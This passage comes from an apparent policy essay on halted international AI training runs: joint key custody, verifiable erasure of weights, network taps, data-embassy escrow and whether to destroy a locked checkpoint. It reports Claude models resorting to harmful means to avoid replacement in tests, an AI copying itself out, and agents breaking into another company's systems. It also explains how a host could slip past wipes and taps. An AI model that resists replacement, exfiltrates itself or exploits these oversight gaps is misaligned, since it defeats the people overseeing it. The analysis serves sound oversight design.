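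A host could try to build a friendly quorum by getting custodians replaced. Six custodians who would refuse to open the checkpoint might still agree to replace an absent member with someone closer to the host, and to do so again a year later, because each change looks like routine administration. To prevent this, the agreement could require eight custodians to approve any change of membership. Alternatively, while a halt is in force, it could let members restore lost shares but not replace anyone.

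## Can the destruction of weights and optimizer state be verified?

Inspectors could verify that a particular machine no longer holds the model, although engineers have only begun to test the method on AI servers. Nobody can yet verify that no copy exists elsewhere. The members would want proof of both, because a host that secretly keeps one good copy loses nothing when the others are destroyed. Destroying the weights matters most, since losing only the optimizer state would delay the host by a few days at most.

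### Destroying the key

The quickest way to destroy an encrypted checkpoint is called cryptographic erasure, which means destroying every copy of its key. The 12-terabyte file can stay where it is because nobody can read it without the 32-byte data key. Encrypted copies that the members have lost track of also become useless, including any the host has.

Joint custody helps because opening a checkpoint takes six of the nine custodians. If any four destroy their shares, including backups and any old shares kept after a refresh, the other five can never open it. A member that destroys its own share therefore needs only three others to do the same. Older checkpoints also become unreadable, because the same joint key protects them.

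The data keys are harder to account for because hourly checkpoints over 80 days would produce 1,920 of them, and a stolen copy of any one would still work after the custodians destroyed their shares. With a key lease, the enclaves would also have to erase the lease key before the host could extract it with a physical attack.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's guidance on erasing data, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, which falls short of certainty. The guidelines replaced a 2014 edition, and NIST's announcement (2025) lists new instructions for erasing keys and a clarification of when keys managed outside the device are "potentially acceptable". Cryptographic erasure is simplest when a drive creates its own key and never releases it. The example project instead deliberately spreads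 the means of recovering its keys over nine countries.

### Erasing or shredding the drives

Destroying a key does nothing to a checkpoint saved without encryption. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises three methods from the NIST guidelines that can be used in that case. "Clear" means overwriting the storage that a user can reach. "Purge" uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks of memory cells, to prevent laboratory recovery. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the drive. The new edition of the guidelines refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to National Security Agency specifications for most technical details.

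Solid-state drives are difficult to overwrite completely because they move data among their memory cells, including some that the computer cannot address. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from SNIA, an association of storage companies, notes that some erasure methods can leave physical copies behind. The built-in Sanitize command covers every location, including those the computer cannot address. However, the drive's own firmware carries out the command, so the owner has to rely on the drive's report of success.

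An owner erasing their own drives can usually trust the firmware to do it. The other members would be relying on the host's drives, and the host may have changed the firmware or kept a drive's encryption key. Shredding the drives avoids this problem because inspectors can watch it without having to trust any software, and drives cost far less than GPUs. But shredding a drive doesn't show whether someone read it beforehand, and inspectors can shred only the drives they know about. Some are outside the servers. For example, NVIDIA's manual for the InfiniBand switches that connect AI servers describes a command for wiping the switch's own solid-state drive.

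### How a machine can prove that it has overwritten its memory

A proof of secure erasure lets inspectors check a machine without trusting its software or firmware. Perito and Tsudik proposed the first cryptographic version for small devices that malware might have infected, and Amodo Design, an engineering company, published tests on AI hardware in 2026. According to samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, it works like this:

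1. The inspectors send the machine a short random number, the seed. The machine uses it to compute enough data to fill all of its memory.
2. The inspectors ask for the data at locations that they choose at random.
3. The machine has to return each piece correctly within a time limit that is too short for recomputing it or fetching it from another machine.

The data look random, so the machine cannot compress them. Once they fill the memory, there is no room for the weights. A machine that reserved 1% of its memory for something else would be missing 1% of the data. It would have a 99% chance of answering one question about the data correctly, but only a 0.004% chance of answering 1,000 correctly.

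The machine has the seed, so without a time limit it could delete data and recompute them when asked. Suppose each piece of data, called a label, were a hash of the one before. A hash function turns any input into a short number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes per second on a server processor, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond time limit. A cheating machine could keep one label in every 40,000, recompute any other label in time, and use more than 99.99% of its memory for the weights.

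To prevent this, each label has to depend on several earlier ones. The designers choose the pattern so that rebuilding a missing label takes a long series of hashes, each using the result of the last, even if the machine has kept many of the other labels. The proof is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the machine can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing label.

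For the processor's memory, Amodo set γ to 65,536, which takes 1.6 milliseconds at the measured speed. The margin is thin because a host with hardware 1.6 times as fast at this calculation would break the condition. The inspectors therefore need to know what hardware the host has. They could also choose a larger γ, which would slow the wipe.

Labels near the start of the sequence are quick to rebuild, so they cannot serve as proof. The machine computes them on the way to the harder ones and then overwrites them. To fill 130 GiB (about 140 GB) in one piece, it would compute 9.1 trillion labels and store 4.4 billion, or about 2,000 computed for every one kept.

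The inspectors could instead send the machine random data, which it could not recompute. Amodo decided against this because sending the 500 terabytes needed for a whole rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. That would be a long interruption for a working data centre, but the members of a halted project could easily wait.

### When other machines can help

The early protocols worked only if nobody could help the machine during the test, so inspectors had to cut off all its communication, for example by jamming its radio signals or putting it in a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that this isolation is unnecessary if any helper is far enough away.

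In their model, the attacker consists of the machine, which has limited memory, and a distant helper with unlimited memory and computing power. The helper may communicate with the machine before the test and between questions, but it is too far away to receive a question and return the answer in time. The inspectors time each reply. A similar safeguard for bank cards times replies to check that the card is near the terminal.

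Bursuc and colleagues proved that a machine that keeps more than a small part of its memory unerased will almost certainly fail under these conditions, and its chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. In their simplest protocol, where the inspectors send all the random data, the proof holds however fast the machine computes. When the machine generates the data from a seed, the proof also assumes an ideal hash function and a limit on how many hashes the machine can compute before it must reply.

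Bursuc and colleagues designed their proof of secure erasure for cheap connected devices, and two of their caveats matter more in a data centre. First, the test does not identify the machine that responds, so inspectors need another way to identify it, such as looking at it. Second, they stress that the proof is not a data erasure tool. It shows that the machine has filled its memory with new data, but does not rule out a laboratory recovering traces of the old data from the hardware.

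In a data centre, the helper can also be a nearby server. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that a server takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server. The difference should be measurable, but he knows of no demonstration. Amodo's one-millisecond time limit is at least 500 times as long as a fetch from another server. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so even a helper 100 km away could in theory answer in time.

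Inspectors who use such a limit therefore have to disconnect the machines from one another or wipe them all at once. Amodo reached the same conclusion about drives, because if inspectors wiped them one at a time, the host could move the weights to a drive they had already checked.

### What Amodo's tests found

Amodo began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Its engineers loaded a stripped-down operating system over the network, with the wiping program built into the operating system's core. If the program overwrote the wrong part of the memory, the computer crashed. They then measured hashing speeds on a server with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and an NVIDIA H200 NVL GPU. The processor and the GPU use different hash functions, each chosen to be fast on its own chip, so that the GPU cannot easily recompute labels for the processor's memory.

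In its first post, Amodo underestimated the work involved because its calculation of the wiping time left out part of the rule that only labels that are hard to rebuild may count. The corrected post applies the full rule, and Amodo recovered much of the lost speed by dividing the memory into small pieces that the machine can fill in parallel. Each piece only needs to be large enough to satisfy q < γ, and smaller pieces need fewer extra labels.

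| What Amodo wiped or estimated | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of working memory and a solid-state drive | More than 1,900 MB of the working memory and the whole drive | Measured |
| 130 GiB of working memory, filled in one piece | About 61 hours | Calculated from the measured hashing speed |
| Working memory of a GB200 tray, filled in small pieces | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the server tests |
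| A 1 TB solid-state drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| GB200 system with 15 TB of drives | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |

Amodo has not yet wiped a GB200 tray, a server unit with four of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Drives take so long to wipe because their advertised speeds apply only to short bursts. The 1 TB drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second but slowed to about 73 to 189 megabytes per second after the first 12 GiB. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the 24 hours.

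Amodo wants to wipe machines quickly so that a working data centre can prove at intervals that it holds nothing undeclared. A halted project's chips are idle, so it loses little by spending a day on wiping. For such a project, the gaps in Amodo's evidence matter more than speed. Amodo has not published timings for the question phase, and its tests measured how fast machines can fill their memory when no one is trying to cheat.

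### What one gibibyte per tray adds up to

The wiping program cannot overwrite itself or the operating system it runs on. Amodo expects the two to occupy less than 1 GiB per system, and says that fitting the GPU drivers into the small operating system needs more work.

A remainder of one gibibyte per tray adds up to 1.07 terabytes over 1,000 trays, and Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about 1 terabyte. If the host's half of the project had 50,000 GPUs in 12,500 trays, the remainder would be 13.4 terabytes, more than the whole 12-terabyte checkpoint. A host that wanted only a usable model could round a trillion weights to half a byte each and store them in 0.5 terabytes, which fits in the remainder of 466 trays.

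These figures are upper limits, because the operating system and drivers take up some of the space. The host would have to write smaller versions of both that still passed the test, and distribute the weights over hundreds of machines. That would take a lot of work, but it is well within the means of a government with 80 days to prepare. To keep the total below half a terabyte across 12,500 trays, the inspectors would have to reduce the usable space to 40 megabytes per tray.

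Once a run is halted, cutting the power is a simpler way to clear the weights and optimizer state left in working memory, which loses its contents soon afterward. If inspectors watched the host switch off every tray at the same time, and the trays stayed off for several minutes, only storage that keeps data without power could still hold the weights.

The drives are then the main problem. Manufacturers commonly build in at least 7% more flash memory than a drive's advertised capacity, and a test that fills only the advertised capacity does not reach this reserve. On a system with 15 terabytes of drives, 7% is about 1 terabyte, so a single tray with altered firmware might hide an entire model. Cankaya lists as an open research question what a cheat could do with flash memory that a wipe cannot reach. Until someone answers it, shredding is the safer choice for drives that have held readable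 weights.

### Why ordinary training scatters copies

Even a perfect wipe covers only the machines inspectors have found. Developers normally train a large model by running many parallel copies, each on its own group of chips and its own part of the data, and combining their gradients at each step. If each copy took up 1,000 GPUs, a run on 100,000 GPUs would keep 100 copies of the weights in memory. Every saved checkpoint is another copy. Spare machines, test systems and broken drives waiting for repair may hold more.

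Weights are also harder to track than nuclear material. Inspectors who examined South Africa's dismantled weapons programme could compare its enriched uranium with its production records to check whether any was missing. A similar check would not reveal copied weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

Logs could record each authorised copy, but Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs would not rule out extraction through side channels. He says this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. In the example project, the developer's machines are on the host's soil.

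### Recording everything that leaves the site

The members cannot search the whole world for copies, but they might be able to show that none left the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world with network taps, devices that copy whatever passes through a cable. In the example project, the procedure would look like this:

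1. All outside connections pass through a gateway, and guards make sure that there are no others.
2. The gateway rewrites the technical fields in each packet that a sender could choose freely, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. This prevents the host from hiding messages in addresses or timing.
3. A tap computes a hash of the contents and sends only this fingerprint to the other members. It does not reveal the data.
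4. The host keeps all the data that it sent and received.
5. Later, the members choose some of the hashes at random. The host must give the matching data to a secure checking facility, which confirms that the hashes match and that the host's declared work explains the data.

At the last step, a host that had sent out the weights would have to either hand them over or admit that it had no data to match the hash. Because a model is large, the members need to check only a small sample of the traffic. If the weights left in 1,000 pieces and the facility examined a random 1% of all traffic, the chance of missing every piece would be 0.004%.

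Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter, made of little more than fused strands of glass, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends to the members, so the host can check that only hashes leave. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers for rewriting the packets, with each side committing to a number before either reveals one.

Companies already use parts of this system. Cankaya mentions the Frankfurt stock exchange, whose operator installed 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet built and tested the complete design and recommend that security specialists try to break it.

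### What the taps would miss

A network tap cannot detect data carried out on removable drives, so the members would also depend on guards and searches at the doors. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring is in place and do not try to work out how to provide it. They also warn that data could leave through unusual channels, such as radio signals or signals on the power line. The assumption of physical monitoring is weaker here because the host government controls access to the site.

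The taps also cannot detect copies sent out before the taps were installed. If the members added them on day 30, the host might already have a checkpoint from that day. It could then finish the run on its own chips in 140 days, instead of 200 from scratch. Taps are therefore much more useful if the members install them before the first training step.

A host could still leak some information through the taps. The checking facility recomputes the model's declared outputs, but it has to tolerate small deviations because results can differ slightly between runs, and the host could hide data in those deviations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster serving customers at full capacity could leak a whole model within days. Better methods for reproducing outputs exactly would reduce how much could leak this way. A site that only trains a model has far fewer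 outputs to hide data in.

Training across several sites causes a different difficulty, because the sites exchange large amounts of data that nobody can interpret by reading. The facility would have to repeat the training steps to confirm that the traffic matched what the host declared. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around the whole cluster, which works if the cluster is in one place. Otherwise, the members would have to tap the much faster links that carry training data.

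Encrypted checkpoints are also hard to verify. If every founder keeps a copy of the encrypted file, 12 terabytes of random-looking data leave the site each time a checkpoint is saved, and the host could have encrypted some of that data with its own key. For other encrypted traffic, Cankaya and colleagues want the host to keep the keys so that the facility can decrypt it later. A project that plans to destroy its keys cannot do this indefinitely. The members would have to finish checking the traffic before destroying anything, or keep checkpoints off the network.

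### Is verifiable deletion still unsolved?

Barnett concludes that "verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem". He considers a state that has trained a dangerous model in the usual way and later promises other states to delete it. Since someone may have copied the weights before outside monitoring began, he recommends watching the developer and its use of chips even after a deletion, though he thinks this might not be enough. He calls the development of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

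For a single machine, his verdict now looks a little too pessimistic. Bursuc and colleagues have a mathematical proof of their method, and Amodo has wiped almost all of a small computer with a version of it. For a halted cluster, the members could also switch off the power and shred the drives. The remaining problems are mostly engineering, plus the risk that the host has a machine or drive missing from the inspectors' list.

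None of these methods refutes Barnett's point about copies elsewhere. Taps, guards and enclaves could make it hard to take a copy out, but only if they were in place from the first day and never failed. They provide evidence only about the channels that the members watched, and a copy could leave through any other. Cankaya, who works at the same institute as Barnett, designed his system to catch undeclared work on known chips, not to prove that no copy of a file exists.

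Cankaya argues that the members do not need perfect security against a host that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a host has to evade every check, and it will not try if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In the example, a secret copy would give the host a 160-day lead. The penalty is harder to estimate, because a host that plans to restart openly will reveal its cheating anyway and may already have accepted the consequences.

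To make a clear accusation, inspectors would also have to distinguish cheating from hardware faults. A tray that fails its checks might have a faulty memory chip, and missing traffic records might result from a broken drive. A cluster of this size has many failures a day, so inspectors would encounter innocent ones long before a deliberate one. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds from an anomaly to a finding of error or malice.

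Barnett notes that even if a host destroyed every copy, other states might be unable to confirm it. The host could open its site, shred its drives and pass every test, and the other members would still have to plan for the possibility that it had kept a copy.

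## Should a halted checkpoint be destroyed or kept under joint lock?

The members should probably lock a halted checkpoint at once and decide a year or more later whether to destroy it. If the halt was a false alarm, they are most likely to discover this in the first year, and during that time a joint copy also lets them respond if the host has secretly kept its own. After that, the checkpoint loses value each year, but a single theft would still end the members' joint control over it. The exception is a model that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, which the members may want to destroy immediately.

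### Three forms of escrow

During a halt, the members could store encrypted copies of the checkpoint in several countries, lock the drives in a safe, or move them to a neutral site.

If every custodian keeps a full encrypted copy at home, no fire, war or government can deprive the others of the file. Keeping it at a single site is riskier. Drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026, according to *Data embassies* in Internet Policy Review. But with copies held separately, the members could never be sure of collecting them all, so if they later chose destruction, they would have to rely on erasing every key.

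The members could instead remove the drives from the machines and put them in a safe, with a lock and a tamper-evident seal from each delegation. Hackers could not reach the disconnected drives, and someone who found a flaw in the encryption would still need the drives. Inspectors could also shred them later. But if the safe is on the host's territory, the host could drill it open. The seals would reveal the break-in to the other members but not prevent it.

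If the drives are kept at a neutral site, the host's police cannot seize them. The best choice would be a country with few GPUs, because such a country could run a stolen model but not finish training it. The members would still have to trust that country to resist pressure from the host.

These arrangements work best together. The members could keep sealed, encrypted drives at two neutral sites and the key shares in their own capitals, so that a thief would have to succeed in several countries at once.

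### How Estonia keeps its data in Luxembourg

Estonia stores backups of its most important government data in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. It had tried a Microsoft cloud in 2014, but this did not give it enough control, according to Euronews (2019). The two governments signed an agreement in June 2017, and the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), contains the full text. Its main terms are:

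- Luxembourg's officials, including its police and army, may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval. In a fire or similar emergency, they may presume that they have it.
- Nobody may search or seize the data, and the equipment is immune from legal process.
- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own.
- Either country may end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must guard the data like its own archives until it finds a legal representative of Estonia.
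- Three arbitrators settle any dispute that negotiation cannot. Each country appoints one, and those two choose a third who is a citizen of neither.

Luxembourg's government explains in the bill that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not cover it, so the agreement had to create similar protections.

ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* reports that each Estonian ministry today prepares a backup from which someone else could rebuild its services, encrypts it and sends it to Luxembourg over a private connection. Estonia can download the data at any time, but nobody can alter or delete it, and each ministry must practise a restoration every year. In 2026 Estonia added a live government cloud at the site. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research company Gartner, says the principle of such arrangements is that the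 home country keeps the keys and the other country holds only the hardware. In 2019 the hosting cost Estonia 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year, according to Euronews, which would be a tiny expense for a project that trains frontier models.

The members of a halted project could adopt most of this. The yearly restoration test would show whether the stored file is the real checkpoint, but they would have to run it inside an enclave to avoid exposing the weights. The notice period is also long enough that the checkpoint would probably no longer give anyone a head start by the end of it.

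The emergency clause is riskier for a checkpoint than for government records, because a state that wanted the drives could claim a fire. The members could station their own guards at the site, or omit the clause and accept that a real fire might destroy one copy. Estonia is the only owner of its data, but nine countries would own the checkpoint and might quarrel or dissolve the project, so they would also need a rule on who may collect the drives.

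Internet Policy Review calls data embassies a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". The bet is fairly safe for Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which has little reason to read Estonian tax records. Far more governments would want a powerful AI model, so the encryption would matter more than the treaty. Countries also have little experience with data embassies. Monaco set up a similar site in Luxembourg after a 2021 agreement, but data embassies had not spread widely by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

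### Reasons to destroy the checkpoint

The members cannot know which attacks on encryption will exist in twenty years. A country that refuses to open the file today may also have a leader in five years who wants to open it. Barnett expects people to disagree about how much risk using a dangerous model carries, and each new government can reopen that argument as long as the model exists.

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines a company discovering that a model it has already released has extremely dangerous capabilities, for example in building biological weapons. The company must be able to shut the model down quickly. Haggstrom thinks keeping the weights afterwards may be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy itself outside the company.

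Only the first of these dangers fully applies to a locked checkpoint, since a model cannot do anything unless someone runs it. But Haggstrom mentions that a related AI system might take the weights. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, which makes this more plausible.

The danger also changes with time. Soon after the halt, a thief with enough chips could use the checkpoint to finish the run far ahead of everyone else. Years later, the main concern is people who could never have trained such a model but could run a stolen one on a few GPUs.

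### Reasons to keep it

Destroying the checkpoint is irreversible, and if the alarm turns out to be false, the members will have lost 80 days of training. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill writes that an international project should, among other things, avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

The investigators also need the model. If the members halted the run because the model seemed to deceive its testers, the investigators would have to repeat the test and examine the weights to find out whether it did or whether the test was faulty. Without an answer, the members would not know what to change in the next run. Safety researchers might want to keep the model longer, to compare it with later ones.

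Some people argue that models should survive for their own sake. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, the company pledged to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- Some users value a particular model.
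- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, but resorted to harmful ones when the testers left it no others.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

The pledge would probably not cover the halted checkpoint in the example, because nobody has released the model or deployed it for significant internal use. It also binds only Anthropic. MacAskill names Anthropic as one of the companies that the project might hire, but under his draft treaty the project would own the models. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to keeping other retired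 models in use.

Haggstrom accepts that these reasons make a considerable case for preservation, and he thinks some precaution about the welfare of AI systems is justified. But he rejects the third reason, arguing that if people have to adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke an AI, they should not have developed that AI. For a halted run, joint lock satisfies most of the case for preservation, since the welfare argument requires only that the weights survive.

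### If the host has a secret copy

The choice depends most on whether the host has hidden a copy, because destroying the jointly held checkpoint would then leave only the host with the model. The other members cannot rule this out, since nobody can yet prove that no hidden copy exists. The table covers the case where the host restarts on its half of the chips and the other eight members respond on theirs.

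| | Members locked the joint copy | Members destroyed the joint copy |
|---|---|---|
| Host has no copy | Host needs 200 days, or 40 if it breaks the lock | Host needs 200 days |
| Host has a secret copy | Host needs 40 days; the others need 40 once six custodians agree | Host needs 40 days; the others need 200 |

Suppose the other countries notice the restart after 10 days and take two days to open the joint copy. They would finish the training run 12 days after the host, compared with 170 days if they had destroyed the copy. To use the joint copy, they need to keep it encrypted outside the host's territory, have a quorum that can unlock it without the host's share, and be able to train across their own sites.

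Finishing the run is a sensible response if the members mainly fear that the host will gain power over them. If they halted because the model might escape human control, finishing the run would create a second dangerous model. The other members could still run the joint copy on a small, isolated cluster to find out what the host's model can do and prepare defences, for example by repairing the software weaknesses that the copy finds.

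A dishonest host might call for destruction. Destroying a checkpoint is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could probably approve it alone. It would then need three other custodians to destroy their shares along with its own. The agreement should therefore require a supermajority for destruction and not count the host's votes towards it.

### A rule for the decision

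The members can compare the expected cost of keeping the checkpoint with the expected cost of losing it. They should destroy it if

L × H > N × V

where L is the chance that the lock fails, H is the harm if it does, N is the chance that the members will rightly need the checkpoint, and V is what it is worth to them if they do.

Suppose the lock has a 1% chance of failing each year. This is much higher than the 0.0015% chance that the host captures a quorum of custodians, because it also covers stolen data keys, flaws in the encryption and a crisis among allies. Suppose also that a failure would do $100 billion of harm and that repeating the 80 days of training would cost $5 billion. The members see a 40% chance that they will rightly want to resume within five years, including a 30% chance in the first year, when investigators are most likely to find that the alarm was false.

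The harm and the value both fall as training methods improve. At the slowest published rate of progress, a checkpoint that saves the project 80 days of training now would, a year later, save about 13 days, or one sixth as much. The table applies that reduction to both the harm and the value from the second year onwards.

| Period | Expected harm from keeping (L × H) | Expected value of keeping (N × V) | Better choice |
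|---|---|---|---|
| All five years, in one decision | 5% × $100 billion = $5 billion | 40% × $5 billion = $2 billion | Destroy |
| First year | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 30% × $5 billion = $1.5 billion | Keep |
| Years two to five | 4% × $17 billion = $0.67 billion | 10% × $0.83 billion = $0.08 billion | Destroy |

If the members have to decide once for all five years, they should destroy the checkpoint immediately. If they can decide again after a year, they should keep it for that year, because that is when they are most likely to need it.

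Whether to destroy the checkpoint or keep it under joint lock depends heavily on how much harm the model could cause, which nobody can estimate well. If the harm would exceed $150 billion, the members should destroy the checkpoint on the first day. The harm from a model that could help a terrorist start a pandemic would easily exceed that.

If there is a chance c that the host has a secret copy, and being able to respond to it is worth R to the other members, they should destroy the joint copy only if L × H > N × V + c × R. With c at 20%, keeping the joint copy in years two to five is worthwhile if R is more than about $3 billion. But R also falls over time, and after about 18 months at the same slow rate of progress, a secret copy would no longer put the host ahead. If the members enforce strict limits on AI research during the halt, a secret copy keeps its advantage for longer, so they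 should wait longer before destroying the joint copy.

### Locking first and deciding later

Anthropic once planned a similar approach for its own models. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing security, Anthropic would first take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures could not reduce the risk enough, it would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. Anthropic has since replaced that version. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggested a plan closer to the situation of a halted run. Safety researchers would study the dangerous model in a disconnected facility until a fixed date, when it would be deleted.

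In the example project, the steps could be:

1. On the day of the halt, the members lock the last checkpoint, erase every readable copy and move the encrypted file into escrow.
2. For 12 to 18 months, investigators study the model at a small neutral site.
3. On a date that the members fixed before the run, they vote on whether to resume, destroy the checkpoint or extend the lock.
4. If they choose destruction, every custodian destroys its share. Inspectors shred the drives and check the machines.

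The second step weakens the lock because the custodians have to open the weights for the investigators, and a thief who obtained the weights could finish the run almost as quickly as with a full checkpoint. The members can reduce this risk by limiting the number of chips at the site. If the project has 100,000 GPUs, the last 20 days of training take two million GPU-days, or 76 years on a rack of 72 GPUs. Such a rack is enough to run the model, so the site's staff could study it but not finish training it. Guards would still have to prevent anyone from carrying the weights away.

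The members also have to decide what happens if the vote in the third step fails. If the checkpoint stays locked, a few members can preserve it indefinitely. If the custodians have to destroy it, a host with a secret copy only needs to block agreement until the deadline. A third option is to keep the checkpoint but make it harder to open after each failed vote.

### Raising the quorum step by step

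Custodians can make a checkpoint harder to open if some of them destroy their shares, because opening it still takes six. As before, the table assumes that each custodian has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of yielding it to the host.

| Shares left | Lock-out | Capture by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0.064% | 0.0015% |
| Eight | 0.58% | 0.0006% |
| Seven | 4.4% | 0.0002% |
| Six | 26% | 0.00003% |
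| Five or fewer | Certain | Impossible |

The members could destroy one share after each failed vote, making the checkpoint unreadable after the fourth. Six custodians together could restore a destroyed share, but they could already open the checkpoint without it.

The custodians can also raise the number of shares needed to recover the key. When they refresh their shares, each normally adds points from a random line that starts at 0. If they use a parabola instead, recovering the toy key takes three shares rather than two. Suppose the added curve is 2x + 4x². The old shares 10, 2 and 5 become 5, 0 and 3 (modulo 11). Custodians 1 and 3 would now get the wrong key, 6, by drawing a line through their two points. All three together would still get 7. In the real project, the members could use this method to raise the threshold from six of nine to seven and then eight. As with any refresh, the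 custodians would have to destroy their old shares.

Both methods also make it easier to destroy the checkpoint. Once only six shares are left, any one custodian, including the host, can make the file unreadable by destroying its own share. A host with a secret copy could use this to destroy the joint copy. The members should either leave out the host's share in a refresh before they raise the quorum, or stop at seven shares, so that the host would still need another custodian's help.

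## Why would a host keep a secret copy, and what have hosts done in nuclear freezes?

A host gains from a secret copy if the copy is worth more to it than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The other members can influence all three, but a penalty deters the host only while it still has something to lose. Governments have faced similar choices in nuclear freezes. North Korea restarted a reactor eight weeks after it announced the end of an eight-year freeze. The head of Iran's atomic energy agency said in 2019 that his country had secretly bought spare tubes for a reactor core it had agreed to disable.

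### What a secret copy is worth

Let G be the value of the copy to the host, d the chance that the other members detect it, and P the cost of the penalty. The host makes the copy if

G > d × P

The most obvious part of G is the time a copy saves. With a copy from day 80 of the example run, the host could finish alone in 40 days instead of 200. This helps only if the host later breaks the halt, which it may think unlikely when it makes the copy.

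A host might also keep a copy as insurance. Neither the host nor the other members can verify that the other side kept nothing, so the host may fear being the only one that obeyed. Even a government that intends to respect the halt could copy the model for this reason.

The host could also use a copy to bargain, by threatening to restart the run unless the other countries give it something, such as more votes. But the threat works only if they believe the copy exists, so the host has to give up some secrecy to make the threat.

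As an example with invented amounts, suppose the host sees a 10% chance that it will want to restart alone, in which case its lead would be worth $50 billion. It also sees a 10% chance that another member will cheat, in which case being able to respond would be worth $30 billion. It values the extra bargaining power at $2 billion. G is then 5 + 3 + 2, or $10 billion. If the others have a 20% chance of detecting the copy, the penalty must exceed $50 billion to deter the host.

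### How a rule of certain destruction raises that value

If the agreement requires the members to destroy the checkpoint after any halt, the host knows from the first day that it can keep anything from the run only by making a secret copy. The copy would also make it the sole owner of the model. In the earlier example, where the others notice a restart after 10 days, the host would finish 170 days ahead of them. If they still had a locked joint copy, the host's lead would be 12 days.

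If the host values its lead in proportion to its length, escrow reduces the restart part of G from $5 billion to $0.35 billion and the bargaining part from $2 billion to $0.14 billion. The insurance part falls too, because escrow lets the host lawfully ask the custodians to open the joint copy if another member cheats. If the host expects a one-in-five chance that they refuse, the insurance part falls from $3 billion to $0.6 billion. G is then about $1.1 billion.

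| Chance that the others detect the copy | Penalty needed if destruction is certain | Penalty needed under escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 billion | $22 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |

Escrow also lets the members penalize the host by refreshing the key shares without it and excluding it from the joint model. They lose this option if they destroy the model.

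The lower figures assume that the other members would finish the run if the host restarted. If they halted because they feared the model might escape human control, they might leave it locked, and a host that foresaw this would expect to keep its full lead. Escrow therefore most weakens the host's motive to copy when the members fear one another more than they fear the model.

If the host sees even a 10% chance that the members will later vote to destroy the checkpoint, G rises from $1.1 billion to about $2 billion. This is a drawback of the plan to lock the checkpoint first and vote on its destruction after a year or more, especially if the host's own votes do not count.

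### Copying before anyone calls a halt

A host can most easily copy the model before the halt, while the chips still hold readable weights and engineers move checkpoints as part of their normal work. Once the members halt the run, they lock the checkpoint, cut the power and send inspectors. A host that wants the option of restarting therefore has to copy the model before it knows whether it will need the copy.

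A host would want a recent copy, because an older one saves it less time. But frequent copying is risky. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, a host that makes a new copy every ten days has a 34% chance of being caught by day 80. A host that knows a halt is coming can copy once, with a 5% chance of being caught.

As a member, the host will often know that a halt is being considered. Its officials see the same test results as the other members and attend the meetings where members discuss stopping. If those discussions take a week, the host has a week to make its copy. The members could shorten that time by stopping the run first and debating afterwards. If the run's keys had to be renewed daily, custodians could end it within a day by refusing the next renewal. Stopping first would not affect copies the host had already made.

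An early copy might not break the rules. Backups are good engineering practice, and an agreement that regulates only what happens after a halt would not penalize a national backup from day 40. Before the first training step, the members should ban national copies, so that any copy found is a breach whatever explanation the host gives.

Barnett expects similar behaviour with hardware. He warns that states anticipating a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand, so that they still have unmonitored computing power when it begins.

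### Hosts that want to avoid getting caught

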